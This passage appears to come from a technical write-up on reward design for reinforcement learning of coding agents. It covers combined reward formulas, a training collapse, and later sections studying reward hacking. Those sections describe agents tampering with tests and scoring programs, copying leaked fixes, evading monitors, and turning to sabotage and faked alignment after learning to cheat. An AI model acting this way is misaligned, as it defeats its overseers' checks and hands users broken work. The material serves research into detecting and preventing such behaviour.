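where F is the score for working code and S is the security score, both between 0 and 1. Suppose F is the share of tests that the script passes. An empty script passes none but has no security flaws, so it earns

0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.4

A script that passes half the tests and has the maximum security penalty earns

0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.3

If a group contains only these two scripts, training makes the empty one more likely. The method's partial credit for code that parses and runs doesn't change this, because it raises the empty script's reward to 0.64 and the other's to 0.48. No user would want either script, but only the one that passes half the tests gives the policy something to build on.

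Adding scores together lets one quality make up for another at a fixed rate. Here, a perfect security score adds as much reward as passing two thirds of the tests. In the pilot evaluation, three of the four models failed every test on all 20 prompts, yet their average reward was 0.40, all of it from the security score.

Changing the weights can fix this example, but it doesn't reliably change what the policy learns. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. Staying within the limit was much easier than answering correctly. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, and only 0.25 had a clear effect.

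### Gates and products

A gate sets a condition that the script must meet before anything else counts:

R = 0 if F < t, otherwise 0.6 · F + 0.4 · S

If the threshold t is 0.5, the empty script earns 0 and the half-working one still earns 0.3, which reverses their order. Using the gate means assuming that no amount of security can make up for code below the threshold. Above the threshold, the two qualities trade off at the same rate as in the sum.

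However, a group gives no signal when every attempt falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 1, both example scripts earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. A lower threshold gives a signal sooner, but it also rewards unfinished work. *COBALT* (2026) reports that rewarding the raw share of tests passed taught models to keep writing partly correct programs.

*RLPF* (2026) describes a compromise in the form of a staircase:

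R = s if the program is wrong, or max(s_top + ε, R_speed) if it is correct

Here s depends on how the program failed, s_top is the highest reward that a wrong program can get, ε is a small positive number, and R_speed rewards efficiency. Wrong programs can earn different rewards, so a group in which every program fails still gives a training signal, but they always earn less than correct ones. This stepped reward still has the usual risk of partial credit, since the highest-scoring failure may be a script that does nothing.

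A third option is to multiply the scores:

R = F · S

Both example scripts now earn 0, since each scores 0 on one quality. Multiplying the scores means that doubling one makes up for halving the other, but nothing makes up for a zero. SMITH's reward for using a tool multiplies correctness by a factor that falls with the number of turns, so a quick wrong answer earns nothing.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding and multiplying two scores, one from a verifier and one from a discriminator, a model that judges how closely an output resembles human demonstrations. The choice made little difference in bug fixing but a large difference on a task called countdown code, where the policy could easily learn to cheat the verifier and the discriminator could easily detect the cheating. A hacked solution could still earn a positive reward under the sum, but under the product its reward fell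 to 0 once the discriminator detected the hack.

If the signals are multiplied, as in SecCoderX's reward, a fully working script that is mistakenly given a security score of 0 gets no reward at all. SecureCodeRL adds the signals instead, so the same script would still get 0.6.

A designer can combine these forms. *StructReward* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images and text, uses

R = 0.10 · format + 0.25 · right + 0.75 · right · steps · (1 + 0.15 · consistency)

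All the terms run from 0 to 1, and "right" is the score for the final answer. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10, however good the reasoning steps look. A correct, well-formatted answer earns between 0.35 and about 1.21, depending on the steps. For a self-written tool, "right" could be the test result and "steps" could be a robustness score.

### Separate reward streams

All three methods produce one number before GRPO compares the attempts. The method of Liu and colleagues, also called GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each quality and then adds the advantages:

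A = 0.6 · (F − mean F) / std F + 0.4 · (S − mean S) / std S

A final step rescales the results across the whole batch. In a group of the two example scripts, the empty one has an advantage of −1 for function and +1 for security, which gives a total of −0.2. The half-working script has a total of +0.2. This reverses the order without a gate, because each difference now counts as one standard deviation, whatever its original size.

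| Method | Empty script | Half the tests, maximum security penalty | How the qualities trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.4 | 0.3 | At a fixed rate |
| Gate at half the tests | 0 | 0.3 | Not at all below the gate, at a fixed rate above it |
| Product | 0 | 0 | In proportion, but nothing makes up for a zero |
| Separate streams (advantage) | −0.2 | +0.2 | At a rate that depends on the spread in the group |

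The argument for separate streams is that adding the scores first loses information. Suppose a group has two attempts and two pass/fail rewards, and the first attempt earns neither. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 whether the second attempt earns one reward or both. Separate streams give −1 and +1 if it earns one, and −2 and +2 if it earns both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO can't distinguish between mixes of rewards with the same total. *Decomposer* (2026) adds that the score with the largest spread can dominate a sum, even if the designer gave the other scores substantial weights.

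But separate streams can magnify trivial differences. If three scripts in a group have a security score of 1 and the fourth has 0.95, the fourth gets a security advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had scored 0.

The method brought modest gains when Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ToolRL's tool-calling data. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on BFCL was 32.8% with separate streams and 30.2% with ordinary GRPO. The share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7% with separate streams and 76.3% with ordinary GRPO. Other teams had found it helpful to remove the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, but in this test doing so left no outputs in the correct format.

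Keeping the reward streams separate doesn't by itself prioritise one reward over another. Another version of the maths experiment added a gate so that only correct answers could earn the length reward. With separate streams, the gate raised accuracy on three of five benchmarks and lowered it slightly on one. With summed rewards, it raised accuracy only on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, and lowered it on three others. The table shows the AIME results.

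| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate streams | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Sum, with gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate streams, with gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

On AIME, only the combination of separate streams and a gate was more accurate than the untrained model, but it produced more long answers than separate streams alone.

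In an experiment on code, Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed and, only when the code was fully correct, a short response. They then added an ungated reward for any program that ran without errors, whether or not it was correct. With separate streams, the share of programs with errors fell on all four benchmarks, in one case from 13.2% to 2.5%. The share of tests passed also fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. The smaller of these drops could be noise, but the pattern fits a policy that learned to avoid crashes even when that made its solutions less correct.

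The method may not work everywhere. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics cards, calls it "the per-channel idea that failed". Separating the goals also did worse in Chambon and colleagues' timing experiments, where 30.3% of attempts were correct after training on correctness and speed as two tasks, compared with 46.2% after training on a single reward that required both.

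### Scoring the five log scripts

The choice between a sum and a gate also changes which of the five log scripts training reinforces. Suppose half the hidden tests contain an old log with a new name and the other half contain no old logs, so scripts B and C pass only the second half. All the scores in this table and the weights (0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for speed) are invented. The gate gives 0 to any script without full marks for both correctness and safety, and gives every other script its weighted sum.

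| Script | Correctness | Safety | Speed | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: works | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: moves only two named files | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C: deletes the logs | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| D: has the shell flaw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| E: rescans the folder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The average sum is 0.74, so B has a slightly positive advantage (+0.06) and training reinforces a script that ignores most logs. Under the gate, B, C and D each have an advantage of −0.81, while A has +1.44 and E has +0.99. Training with the gate therefore strongly reinforces E, the slow script, at first. Once most attempts resemble A or E, E's reward falls below the average and training starts to discourage it.

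The gate doesn't distinguish between B, which leaves files where they were, and C, which destroys them. If the policy can write only scripts like these, the reward won't steer it toward the harmless one. The designer could fix this by giving −1 to any script that destroys files. Multiplying the scores would create a different problem in this example, because E would get 0 for its speed score of 0 while B would get 0.5. A designer who multiplies scores should therefore reserve 0 for faults that make a script unacceptable.

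### How SMITH's training collapsed

An early version of SMITH shows how hard it can be to find the fault in a combined reward. In an appendix, Tam and colleagues describe a training run in which the reward for writing a tool was a sum:

R = r_format + r_eval + 0.5 · r_judge

The format reward was 0.5 if the code contained the function named in the schema, plus 0.5 if the function's parameters matched. The evaluation reward ran from 0 to 1, as in the final version. The judge was a fixed model with 30 billion parameters and gave a score between −0.5 and 1.

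For five steps, training went well. At step 6, many schemas suddenly named functions that didn't exist. In one case, the schema named a function called `find_lcm`, for finding the lowest common multiple of some numbers. The code could have looked like this invented example:

```python
def common_divisor(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a

def lcm_of_numbers(numbers):
    result = 1
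    for n in numbers:
        result = result * n // common_divisor(result, n)
    return result
```

The arithmetic is right, but calling `find_lcm` gives an error. Other schemas listed parameters that didn't match the code. The table counts both faults as structural failures.

| Step | Structural failures | Named function missing | Average evaluation reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
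| 1 | 34.9% | 23.4% | 0.386 | 1.363 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.557 | 2.026 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.662 | 2.123 |
| 6 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.500 | 1.641 |
| 7 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 0.332 | 1.402 |

The appendix text gives the failure rate at step 6 as 19.3% (46 of 238 attempts). The table's percentages fit 46 failures out of 192, so the two rates probably describe the same failures with different totals.

Tam and colleagues trace the collapse to two verifiers that treated the same fault differently. If the named function was missing, the structural check gave the tool 0 and ended the attempt, but the judge's scoring rule only halved its score. Suppose the judge gives such a tool 0.4 after halving. The tool then earns

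0 + 0 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2

The paper calls this a gradient leak because a tool that can't run still earns a positive reward. But training reinforces the tool only if its advantage is positive, which requires the group's average reward to be below 0.2. The average across the run was between 1.4 and 2.1, so in a typical group the broken tool would have a strongly negative advantage.

The leak matters when nearly every attempt in a group fails. If one of eight broken tools earns 0.2 and the others earn 0, that tool's advantage is +2.65, and the policy learns to write the kind of broken tool that the judge scores above 0. Such groups were probably rare at step 5, when only 2.6% of attempts failed.

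The account is also inconsistent. Tam and colleagues write that failed attempts ended before the judge scored them. If so, the judge gave broken tools no credit, and the leak can't have caused the collapse.

Their other explanation doesn't depend on the leak. Tools with several helper functions did well on the test questions in steps 3 to 5, and the judge's instructions favoured well-divided code with descriptive names. The policy may have learned to write more and more helper functions until the function named in the schema disappeared. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by repeating the run with a different judge.

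The evaluator also changed after step 5, when the researchers replaced it with a copy of the current policy. This can't explain the structural failures at step 6, because the policy had so far learned only from the old evaluator's scores. Nor does it explain much of the drop in the evaluation reward at that step. Tools that reached the evaluator answered 5.26 of 8 questions on average, compared with 5.44 at step 5. With 23.9% of attempts counted as 0, the expected average is

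(1 − 0.239) · 5.26 / 8 ≈ 0.500

which matches the table. At step 7, however, the same calculation implies that the surviving tools answered only about 3.7 of 8 questions. By then, either the tools themselves had become worse or the new evaluator was using them badly.

### Which design rules the run supports

Tam and colleagues draw five rules from the collapse. The run supports some of them much better than others.

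| Rule | Support from this run |
|---|---|
| Log each kind of structural failure separately | Good: the separate rates identified the main fault at step 6 |
| If a fault earns 0 from the verifier, it should earn 0 from the judge | Weak: the arithmetic supports it, but the judge may never have scored the broken tools |
| Ignore the judge's score unless the tool passes the verifier | Weak, for the same reason |
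| Put the verifier's requirements in the judge's instructions, with an example of a bad tool | Weak: nobody tested the new instructions separately |
| Enforce structural requirements with a fixed rule, not with the judge | None: this run already had a fixed rule, and failures rose anyway |

The second and third rules are still sensible, because they add almost no overhead and close a loophole that could matter in another run. The final version of SMITH doesn't clearly follow them. The corrected code in the appendix gives a tool 0 if the named function is missing, but the formula for the final version still halves the judge's score for any mismatch. The final version also puts that score in a separate stream, although the appendix advises against adding the judge's score to the reward independently. This doesn't close the loophole, since a broken tool can still have a positive advantage for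 the judge's score. The final version trained successfully anyway, so partial credit from a judge doesn't always lead to a collapse.

### What to log during training

An average reward can hide the cause of a problem. When the average evaluation reward fell from 0.662 to 0.500, every tool could have become slightly worse, or about a quarter could have failed completely while the rest stayed the same. The first would call for a closer look at the tools or the evaluator, and the second for fixing the names in the schemas.

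Tam and colleagues recommend logging the rates of missing functions, mismatched parameters and structural failures overall, and raising an alert when the overall rate exceeds 10%. The alert would have gone off at step 6, but the average reward also dropped sharply at that step, and the structural failure rates had looked healthy at step 5, so the separate rates would have helped diagnose the collapse but not predict it. The alert would also have gone off at steps 1 and 2, so it is useful only after the early failures have subsided.

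An earlier warning would require tracking something that changed before the failures began. If helper functions caused the failures, the average number of functions per tool should have risen between steps 3 and 5, so logging it would also have tested that explanation. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends checking the parts of the reward first when reward and accuracy diverge.

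A developer can log each score in any combined reward separately, averaging only over the attempts that reached that check. The spread of each score within groups shows which one dominates a sum, and the share of groups with no signal shows whether a gate is too strict. The most direct test for a leak is to count failed attempts with a positive advantage. In the example with SecureCodeRL's weights, this count would include the empty script at the first update.

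## When the agent games the check

A count of failed attempts with a positive advantage includes only the failures that the verifier detects, so it misses attempts that cheat the verifier, which the log records as successes. Cheating is a greater risk with an agent that writes and runs code than with one that chooses from a list of tools. The tool `move_old_files` can only move files, but a script can open any file its permissions allow, which may include the tests, the expected results or the program that calculates the reward. If the sandbox has network access, the agent can also look for a finished solution online.

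### Accidents and shortcuts

A wrong script can pass a weak test by accident. Suppose the agent writes script B because `app.log` and `db.log` were the only logs it saw in the folder. That is an honest mistake. Now suppose the agent opened the test file, found the two names there and wrote B to match. The script is the same, so the verifier can't distinguish the two cases by testing the script and needs a record of what the agent did.

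A shortcut can even produce a perfect script. If the agent finds script A in a folder of reference solutions and copies it, the user gets a good tool. But training reinforces searching for existing answers, which won't help with a request that nobody has solved before.

Most known shortcuts involve finding the answer, tampering with the check, or fitting the code to the check, as with the false speed-ups of GPU kernels. Many wrong solutions pass without any of these. Rajan sampled 400 rewarded attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a public training set from Nvidia, and could compare 384 of them with the reference solution. Language models judged nine of these (2.3%) to be wrong fixes. Seven were incomplete or broke something else, and two passed because the tests checked only unrelated changes. All nine look accidental. The older training set he audited also contained more deliberate cases, such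 as a patch that returned stored answers when it detected the test.

### Which shortcuts paid

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team measured shortcuts during training on software repair tasks. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then labelled the behaviour in a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts, 60.0% of which passed the tests.

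| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Pass rate of these attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the scoring program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
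| Looking up the fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |

Retrieving a finished solution was the only shortcut with a pass rate well above average. The team infers that cleaning the environments had removed much of the advantage of the other shortcuts. That may be right, but the table isn't enough to show it, because agents may take shortcuts mainly on tasks they are failing. Suppose that on some hard tasks, honest attempts succeed 30% of the time and attempts with a shortcut succeed 50% of the time. The shortcut helps on those tasks, even if its pass rate is below the overall average. A fairer test would compare attempts at the same task with and without the shortcut. GRPO compares attempts at the same task in every group, so it could reinforce a shortcut that looks unhelpful in the table.

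### A monitor that lowers the reward

To discourage shortcuts, the team added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network accesses, final patch, and the files it opened and edited. The monitor compares these with a list of suspicious patterns, each of which specifies the evidence to look for, the risk and the response. When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the monitor penalizes that attempt's tokens. Periodically, an agent reviews a sample of recent attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or set off the monitor, and adds any new recurring shortcut to the list.

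The team then used three versions of SWE-bench to compare models trained with and without the monitor. A clean success passes the tests without setting off the monitor, and a shortcut success passes them but sets it off. The last column shows the sum of the two, which is the ordinary test score.

| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Clean successes | Shortcut successes | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
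| Verified | No | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
| Verified | Yes | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |
| Multilingual | No | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.49% |
| Multilingual | Yes | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.17% |
| Pro | No | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.04% |
| Pro | Yes | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.40% |
| Average | No | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| Average | Yes | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

Whether the monitor helped depends on how cheating is scored. It raised successes without cheating by 20.3 percentage points but lowered the ordinary score, which counts cheating as success, by 7.7 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained without the monitor solves 77.8% of the problems if cheating counts and 36.5% if it doesn't. A leaderboard that checks only the tests would show the higher number. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported a similar effect. Most of one frontier model's successful fixes were copies of the published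 fix, and its score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project's history and the web.

The main weakness of the result is that the monitor used in training also defines a clean success. The model could have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses, and these would count as clean. The ordinary score gives a partial check, since it doesn't depend on the monitor. If the model had switched to equally effective shortcuts of this kind, its ordinary score would probably have stayed about the same. The score fell instead, which suggests that the model gave up some successes but doesn't prove that the remaining ones were honest. A stronger check would score both models with a second detector that wasn't used in training.

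The 20-point gain is also weak evidence of greater skill. Without the monitor in training, 37.76% of attempts set off the alarm when the team tested the model, and the other 62.24% passed the tests at a rate of

40.22 / 62.24 ≈ 64.6%

With the monitor, 98.69% of attempts raised no alarm, and they passed at a rate of

60.53 / 98.69 ≈ 61.3%

So clean successes rose because more attempts were clean, not because clean attempts succeeded more often. The two groups may contain different tasks, since the first model could have made clean attempts mainly on easy ones. Part of the gap also arose because the clean successes of the model trained without the monitor fell sharply late in training.

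### Cleaning the environment

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team on two models with 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters, describes how the team combined several defences against cheating. Before reinforcement learning, the team took examples of the model cheating, had the model correct its reasoning, and trained it on the corrected versions. The team also removed leftover files that could reveal a solution, cut off each project's history at the starting point of the task, and restricted network access.

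A separate "hack agent" then searched the environments for weaknesses. It found many that the team had not seen in training, and it kept finding more after each clean-up. The team stopped searching once the agent could no longer cheat in any environment, but kept auditing attempts during training. A grader set the reward to 0 whenever the evidence confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked answer.

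This last step also affects the other attempts in the group. Suppose one of four attempts passes honestly, one passes with a leaked answer and two fail. MiMo's method subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation:

| Attempt | Advantage before correction | Advantage after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Success with a leaked answer | +0.5 | −0.25 |
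| Each failure | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The correction discourages the shortcut and reinforces the honest success more strongly. But if the group has no honest success, every corrected reward is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group and the shortcut is penalized no more than an honest failure.

By the team's own count, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training runs of both models. That figure reflects all the defences combined, so we can't tell from it which ones mattered.

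The grader also ranked successful attempts by the quality of their code. Without the ranking, models increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed checks on inputs or added features nobody had asked for, all of which can make tests more likely to pass. Such habits would be especially harmful in a stored tool, because later callers would not see the errors.

Other audits also found that clean-up works but rarely catches everything. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) had three frontier models try to cheat on 1,860 terminal tasks without seeing the verifier's code. They succeeded on 409 of the tasks (22%), as judged by a language model with some human checking. Blocking one route often left another open. The models were told to cheat, so the figure measures how exploitable the tasks are rather than how often agents cheat unprompted. Rajan reports that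 the project's repair method reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at such attacks on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Rajan also tested SWE-bench Pro V2, a version of the benchmark whose maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found a wrong patch that passed the tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Another agent spent up to an hour on each of 61 scientific tasks and could not cheat on any of them. But in five of 40 scientific tasks, the grader accepted reference answers that Rajan had deliberately corrupted, for instance by scaling the numbers, so an agent's failure to find a weakness doesn't prove that none exists.

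A language-model judge may miss a failed repair. In Rajan's earlier experiment, a judge classified seven of eight weak tasks as fixed by new tests, but when he ran the tests, he found that they had fixed only one.

### Looking for answers that aren't there

Removing the answer from an environment may not stop an agent from searching for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard problems from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, with three attempts at each. None of the problems came from public benchmarks. The sandbox had no network access and no trace of the later fix, and the agents could only read the code and propose a solution.

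Nearly every model still tried to look up the answer at least once. The models usually began by working on the task itself and turned to the project's history when they got stuck. Some then examined deleted parts of the history or searched the rest of the computer. Only two of the 20 tasks prompted no attempts, and both were among the easier ones.

The study includes MiMo-V2.6-Flash, so it offers an outside check on Xiaomi's training. The model searched for the answer in four of the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM. Two MiniMax models did so in nine each, and Claude Opus 4.8 in none, apart from one search of installed software that Gui considers ordinary for that task. Each task was attempted three times, so MiMo searched in at least four of 30 attempts, or 13%. Xiaomi's figure of 2% is consistent with this because it counts only attempts that used a leaked answer. Still, the result suggests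 a gap in the defence, because a reward that drops to 0 only after a successful search doesn't discourage unsuccessful ones. The study leaves out Qwen's models, so it doesn't provide the missing check on the Qwen Team's monitor.

Gui argues that models learn this behaviour in training environments that leak the answer. That is plausible, but he didn't compare models trained with and without such leaks. His categories also count some commands that an honest programmer or agent might use when stuck on a problem, such as listing the installed libraries.

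### Telling the agent not to cheat

Clear instructions are the easiest remedy to try. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested how much such instructions help. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 terminal tasks. Software recorded every time an agent read or changed these files, so the measurement didn't depend on a judge. Five agents attempted each task under five sets of instructions. The table shows how often the agents opened the files.

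| Agent | No warning | General warning against cheating | Warning about a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

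A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the agents but not for Gemini. Specific instructions worked much better, but a designer can give them only for known weaknesses. Even a specific rule can leave a loophole. GLM-5.2 reasoned that an order not to read the folder's contents might still allow it to run the files inside.

The rates in the first column may overstate bad intent. Roth and colleagues write that a note in the folder contained an instruction not to explore it, but the note in their appendix has only a description of the files and no prohibition. Without a warning, an agent could reasonably treat the folder as part of the task. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. Disclosing this is much less worrying than hiding it, but the software records both in the same way. On the other hand, the software misses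 every shortcut that doesn't involve the folder.

No single test measures how much a model cheats in general. Roth and colleagues ran four of the agents, all except Gemini, on two other benchmarks. The agents cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task, but on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench.

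### What else the model learns

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also behave badly elsewhere. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's summary of a 2025 experiment. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage research, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to share its developers' aims, though none of this was part of the coding tasks.

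Presenting the cheating as acceptable during training removed this wider effect, although the model still learned to cheat. Perhaps a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to break rules in general, while a model with permission learns only how to do a particular task. Giving permission does little to improve the tools, since a permitted shortcut still produces a script that may not work for the user.

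How the permission reaches the model seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, again with hints about how to cheat. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Both experiments used hints, so neither shows how often the problem would arise if a model had to discover the shortcuts itself.

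Teaching a model good values beforehand may not prevent the cheating either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model that had received character training, which teaches a model to follow chosen rules or values. The model still learned to cheat when its coding environments rewarded cheating.

Evidence from models in real use is less direct. After several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic could not find a single root cause. It reported that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models and suggested that better training environments explained the change, a hypothesis supported by some evidence but not by a controlled comparison. The company's pre-release checks had not revealed such severe problems, so it added new checks, including a task with no permitted solution.

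### Whether penalties teach concealment

With any monitor, the policy may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to cheat. It is penalized only when the monitor flags a shortcut, so it still gets the full reward for any shortcut the monitor misses.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in three environments where it could cheat, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. In the coding environment, they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor detected cheating. They tested two realistic monitors, a trained detector and an LLM judge, and most runs with either one still ended in cheating. Both monitors had been accurate before the model's training began, but the model learned to exploit their mistakes.

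Simulated monitors with random mistakes did at least as well as the realistic ones, even when they were less accurate. A model can't exploit mistakes that follow no pattern, so the only question is whether cheating pays on average. Suppose a successful attempt earns 3.5 points, a failed one earns 0.5 and an alarm costs 3. If the monitor is right with probability a, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, the average rewards are

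cheating: 3.5 − 3a

honest work: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

With a = 0.9 and s = 0.35, cheating earns 0.8 and honest work earns 1.25, which matches the figures that Wong and colleagues give. Honest work earns more whenever

a > 1 − s/2

When honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time. On easier tasks, where honest attempts succeed 70% of the time, that threshold falls to 65%. This helps explain another of their findings, that adding easier problems reduced cheating.

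Monitors that gave the model a stronger training signal suppressed more cheating, but the model also learned to evade them more often, so a very large penalty can backfire. In the other two environments, which involved medical advice and short biographies, Wong and colleagues used these lessons to design better monitors, some of which brought cheating back down to its level before training. Penalties therefore risk causing concealment but do not always cause it, at least in a model of this size.

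The risk is probably lower when the monitor relies on records of actions than when it judges the text of an answer. An agent can mislead a judge with a persuasive comment in a script, but it can't alter a read-only log of the files it opened. The Qwen Team's monitor uses such records, though it still has to interpret them.

If the designer can repair the environment so that a shortcut no longer works, no penalty is needed. When the agent writes its own tool, the designer can run the hidden tests and the scoring program on a separate machine after the agent has finished, so the agent can't read or change them. It can still write a faulty tool that passes if the tests are weak. A penalty remains useful for shortcuts that the designer can't remove, such as looking up a published solution when the task needs internet access.

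## How much of the space of APIs and scripts training data can cover

Even a reward that the agent can't game applies only to the scripts the agent writes during training. Afterwards, users will ask for tools that combine different functions, in different orders, and run on different data. How well those tools work depends partly on how much of this variety the training tasks covered.

### Counting the combinations

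An API (application programming interface) is a set of functions that one program offers to others. A file system's API, for example, has functions to list, move and delete files. Suppose an agent has 1,000 API functions available, and each script calls three different ones in a particular order. The number of possible sequences is

1,000 × 999 × 998 = 997,002,000

An API with 1,000 functions allows about a billion different sequences of three calls. A training set of 100,000 tasks, each with a different sequence, would cover about 0.01% of them. This count leaves out arguments, loops, conditions and API versions. If each function had ten settings that mattered, the total would be a thousand times larger.

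Coverage is thin even in very large training sets. Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple generated 458,752 tasks for 64 simulated apps with 10,472 functions in total (*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, 2026). The median app has 144 functions, which allow 2,924,064 ordered triples of different functions. With 1,024 tasks per app, the agent used only 51% of the functions in the median app.

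### The reply from software testing

Software testers also face too many combinations to test. They argue that many faults appear when just two or three factors interact, so a good test suite doesn't need every combination. Pairwise testing requires only that each pair of factors occurs together in at least one test.

There are 499,500 pairs of functions among 1,000. A script with three functions contains three pairs, so covering every pair takes at least

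499,500 / 3 = 166,500 scripts

The true minimum is slightly higher, at 166,667. Each function must be paired with 999 others, and each script pairs it with only two, so it has to appear in at least 500 scripts. Either number is about 6,000 times smaller than the number of ordered triples.

The reply holds when a fault comes from a mismatch between two functions. If one function returns a file's age in seconds and another takes it in days, any script that passes the age from the first to the second without converting it is wrong, whatever else the script does. One test of that pair can reveal the mistake.

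Covering each pair of API calls in only one order can miss failures. For example, a script that reads a file and then moves it works, but one that moves the file and then reads the old path fails. Covering each pair in both orders takes at least 333,000 scripts.

State is a bigger problem. Suppose `archive_log` silently replaces any file of the same name in the archive, and `create_log` starts a new log. A script destroys the first log if it archives `app.log`, creates a new `app.log` and then archives that one. If the archive starts empty, the fault appears only after all three calls. This sequence calls `archive_log` twice, so it isn't among the 997,002,000 counted above. But if the archive already holds an `app.log`, a single call reveals the fault. Varying the starting data can therefore replace some of the longer sequences.

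Testers use pairwise coverage to find faults in one existing program. A policy writes a new program each time, so training on a pair once doesn't guarantee that it will handle the pair correctly later.

### Why a new task costs more than its text

A language model can easily write 100,000 requests, but each request also needs an environment to run the script in and a verifier to score it reliably. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) points out that every new environment has its own states, rules and dependencies, which the success criteria have to reflect.

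In Szot and colleagues' system, SynthAPI, each task has an instruction, a starting database, a verifier and a program that solves the task. A language model writes all four. The system keeps a task only if

v(start) = 0 and v(after the solver has run) = 1

where v is the verifier's verdict. In other words, the verifier has to reject an agent that does nothing and accept the solver's result.

The verifier may still accept wrong solutions, as may the usual check on software-repair tasks. The same model also writes both the solver and the verifier, so both may be based on the same misreading of the instruction.

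### Puzzles with exact answers

Puzzle generators avoid most of this work. Each is a short program that produces a question and its exact answer at a chosen difficulty, so it can supply unlimited tasks with a reliable verifier. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes RLVE, a collection of 400 problem environments that raises the difficulty when the policy's accuracy exceeds 90%. Results improved predictably as the number of environments grew.

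Tam and colleagues trained SMITH on 13 types of puzzle and tested it on ten others, including calendar arithmetic and syllogisms. The table compares SMITH's percentage accuracy with that of four other methods based on 4-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Training | Seen types | Unseen types | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATM | None | 77.6 | 58.3 | −19.3 |
| CRAFT | None | 74.1 | 76.5 | +2.4 |
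| LATM, distilled | Imitates GPT-4.1 | 81.7 | 65.8 | −15.9 |
| ReTool, distilled | Imitates a 32-billion-parameter model | 92.2 | 63.2 | −29.0 |
| SMITH | Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 79.9 | −5.3 |

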